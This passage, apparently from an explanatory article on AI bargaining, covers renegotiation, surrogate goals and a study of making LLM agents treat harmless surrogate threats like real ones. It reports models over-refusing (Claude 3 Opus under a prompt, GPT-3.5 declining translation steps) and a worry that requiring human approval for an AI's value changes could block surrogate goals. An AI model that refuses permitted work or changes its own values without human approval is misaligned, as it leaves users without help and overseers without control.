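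Software agents could instead renegotiate when bargaining fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a method in which each side submits a program that bargains as it normally would. If the result would be a conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with an outcome both sides prefer. For example, two AI systems that together demand more than there is to divide might still fight for control but agree not to use doomsday weapons.

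Making conflict less harmful can encourage higher demands. Suppose an agent can have 50 units for certain, or demand 60 and risk a conflict. If conflict leaves it with nothing, demanding 60 is better on average only if the chance of the other side accepting is above 5/6. If renegotiation guarantees it 30 units after a conflict, a chance above 2/3 is enough. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, counterparts would therefore take part in renegotiation only if doing so didn't encourage higher demands. How they could establish this is an open question. The parties may also disagree about which improvement on conflict to adopt, since some favour one side more than others do.

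### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market. She threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business if he stays. Bob has handed the decision to an AI agent and told it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn $100 instead. If the agent refuses and she carries out her threat, Bob loses nothing.

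Alice will switch only if the new threat is at least as good for her as the old one. Suppose Bob's departure would earn her $300 and cost him $400, the advertisements would cost him $500, and carrying out either threat would cost her $100. Suppose also that Bob's agent gives in to 40 per cent of threats, and that Alice always carries out a threat if the agent refuses. She then expects 0.4 × $300 − 0.6 × $100 = $60 from either threat. Bob's expected loss is 0.4 × $400 + 0.6 × $500 = $460 if she threatens him with advertisements, but only 0.4 × $400 = $160 if she threatens to burn money.

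If the agent gave in to only 20 per cent of threats to burn money, Alice would expect to lose $20 by making one, so she would go back to the advertisements. An agent that takes surrogate threats less seriously because they are harmless therefore gives Bob no protection.

The agent should not concede more readily either. If it gave in to 60 per cent of surrogate threats, Alice would expect $140 and Bob would lose $240 on average. Bob would also attract new threats. A rival who would gain only $140 from Bob's departure expects to lose $4 by threatening an agent that gives in 40 per cent of the time, but to gain $44 if the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time.

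If both threats are equally good for Alice, she may still choose the advertisements. Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertisements, but this changes how the agent treats someone who doesn't know about the surrogate goal. He could instead choose a surrogate that costs Alice slightly less, such as burning $99. She would then expect $60.60 and prefer the harmless threat.

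Alice also has to believe that the agent will react as Bob says. But Bob doesn't need to know how likely she was to threaten him, as he would to choose a suitable sum to pay her to leave him alone. And unlike a commitment never to give in, the surrogate goal leaves her no worse off, so she has no reason to resist it.

An agent may have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If Bob's agent first commits to its demands and then adopts the goal, Alice may suspect that it demanded more because it knew her threats would soon be harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk also worries that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval. Such a system could not adopt a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change.

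### A test in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models react to surrogate threats as they do to ordinary ones. They built 101 scenarios, each with both kinds of threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. Its ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and its surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of its own money.

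The researchers compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to answer a surrogate threat as it would have answered the ordinary threat.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally to respond to the translation.
- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

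The three-step procedure runs each step in a separate conversation, so the model that makes the decision receives only an ordinary threat. It therefore can't refuse on the grounds that the real threat is harmless.

The researchers first needed a model that sometimes gave in to threats. In early trials, some models never did, which would have made matching responses trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as often as to real ones. The researchers wrote prompts to correct both problems, so the experiments don't show how the models would respond to threats without those prompts.

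They sampled 20 responses to each threat and calculated the squared difference between the rates at which the model gave in to ordinary and surrogate threats. If a model gave in to an ordinary threat 8 times and to the surrogate threat 14 times, for example, the rates would be 0.4 and 0.7 and the squared difference 0.09. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse on every model. It also changed responses to ordinary threats, which the other methods left almost unchanged.

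The ranking of the best two methods is uncertain. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats in the three-step procedure that they had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning worked better on GPT-3.5's own answers than on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

A surrogate goal should affect only how an agent responds to threats. For example, Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money protesting against an artist who burns banknotes. To test this, the researchers wrote 1,216 further scenarios in which someone's money might burn but nobody was making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about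 9 points.

The simple prompt also sometimes harmed unrelated work. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on tests of general ability, mostly because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores did not fall. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure had little or no effect on unrelated work. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure because it has smaller side effects.

These models are now several generations old, but the larger gap in the evidence is that the experiments included no threatener. They measured whether the target responded correctly, not whether someone like Alice would notice the surrogate goal, believe in it and change her threat. The models could also only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own. It isn't clear what the matching response to burning money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how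 much other agents can extract with each kind of threat, which would show whether a surrogate goal leaves the target no easier to exploit.
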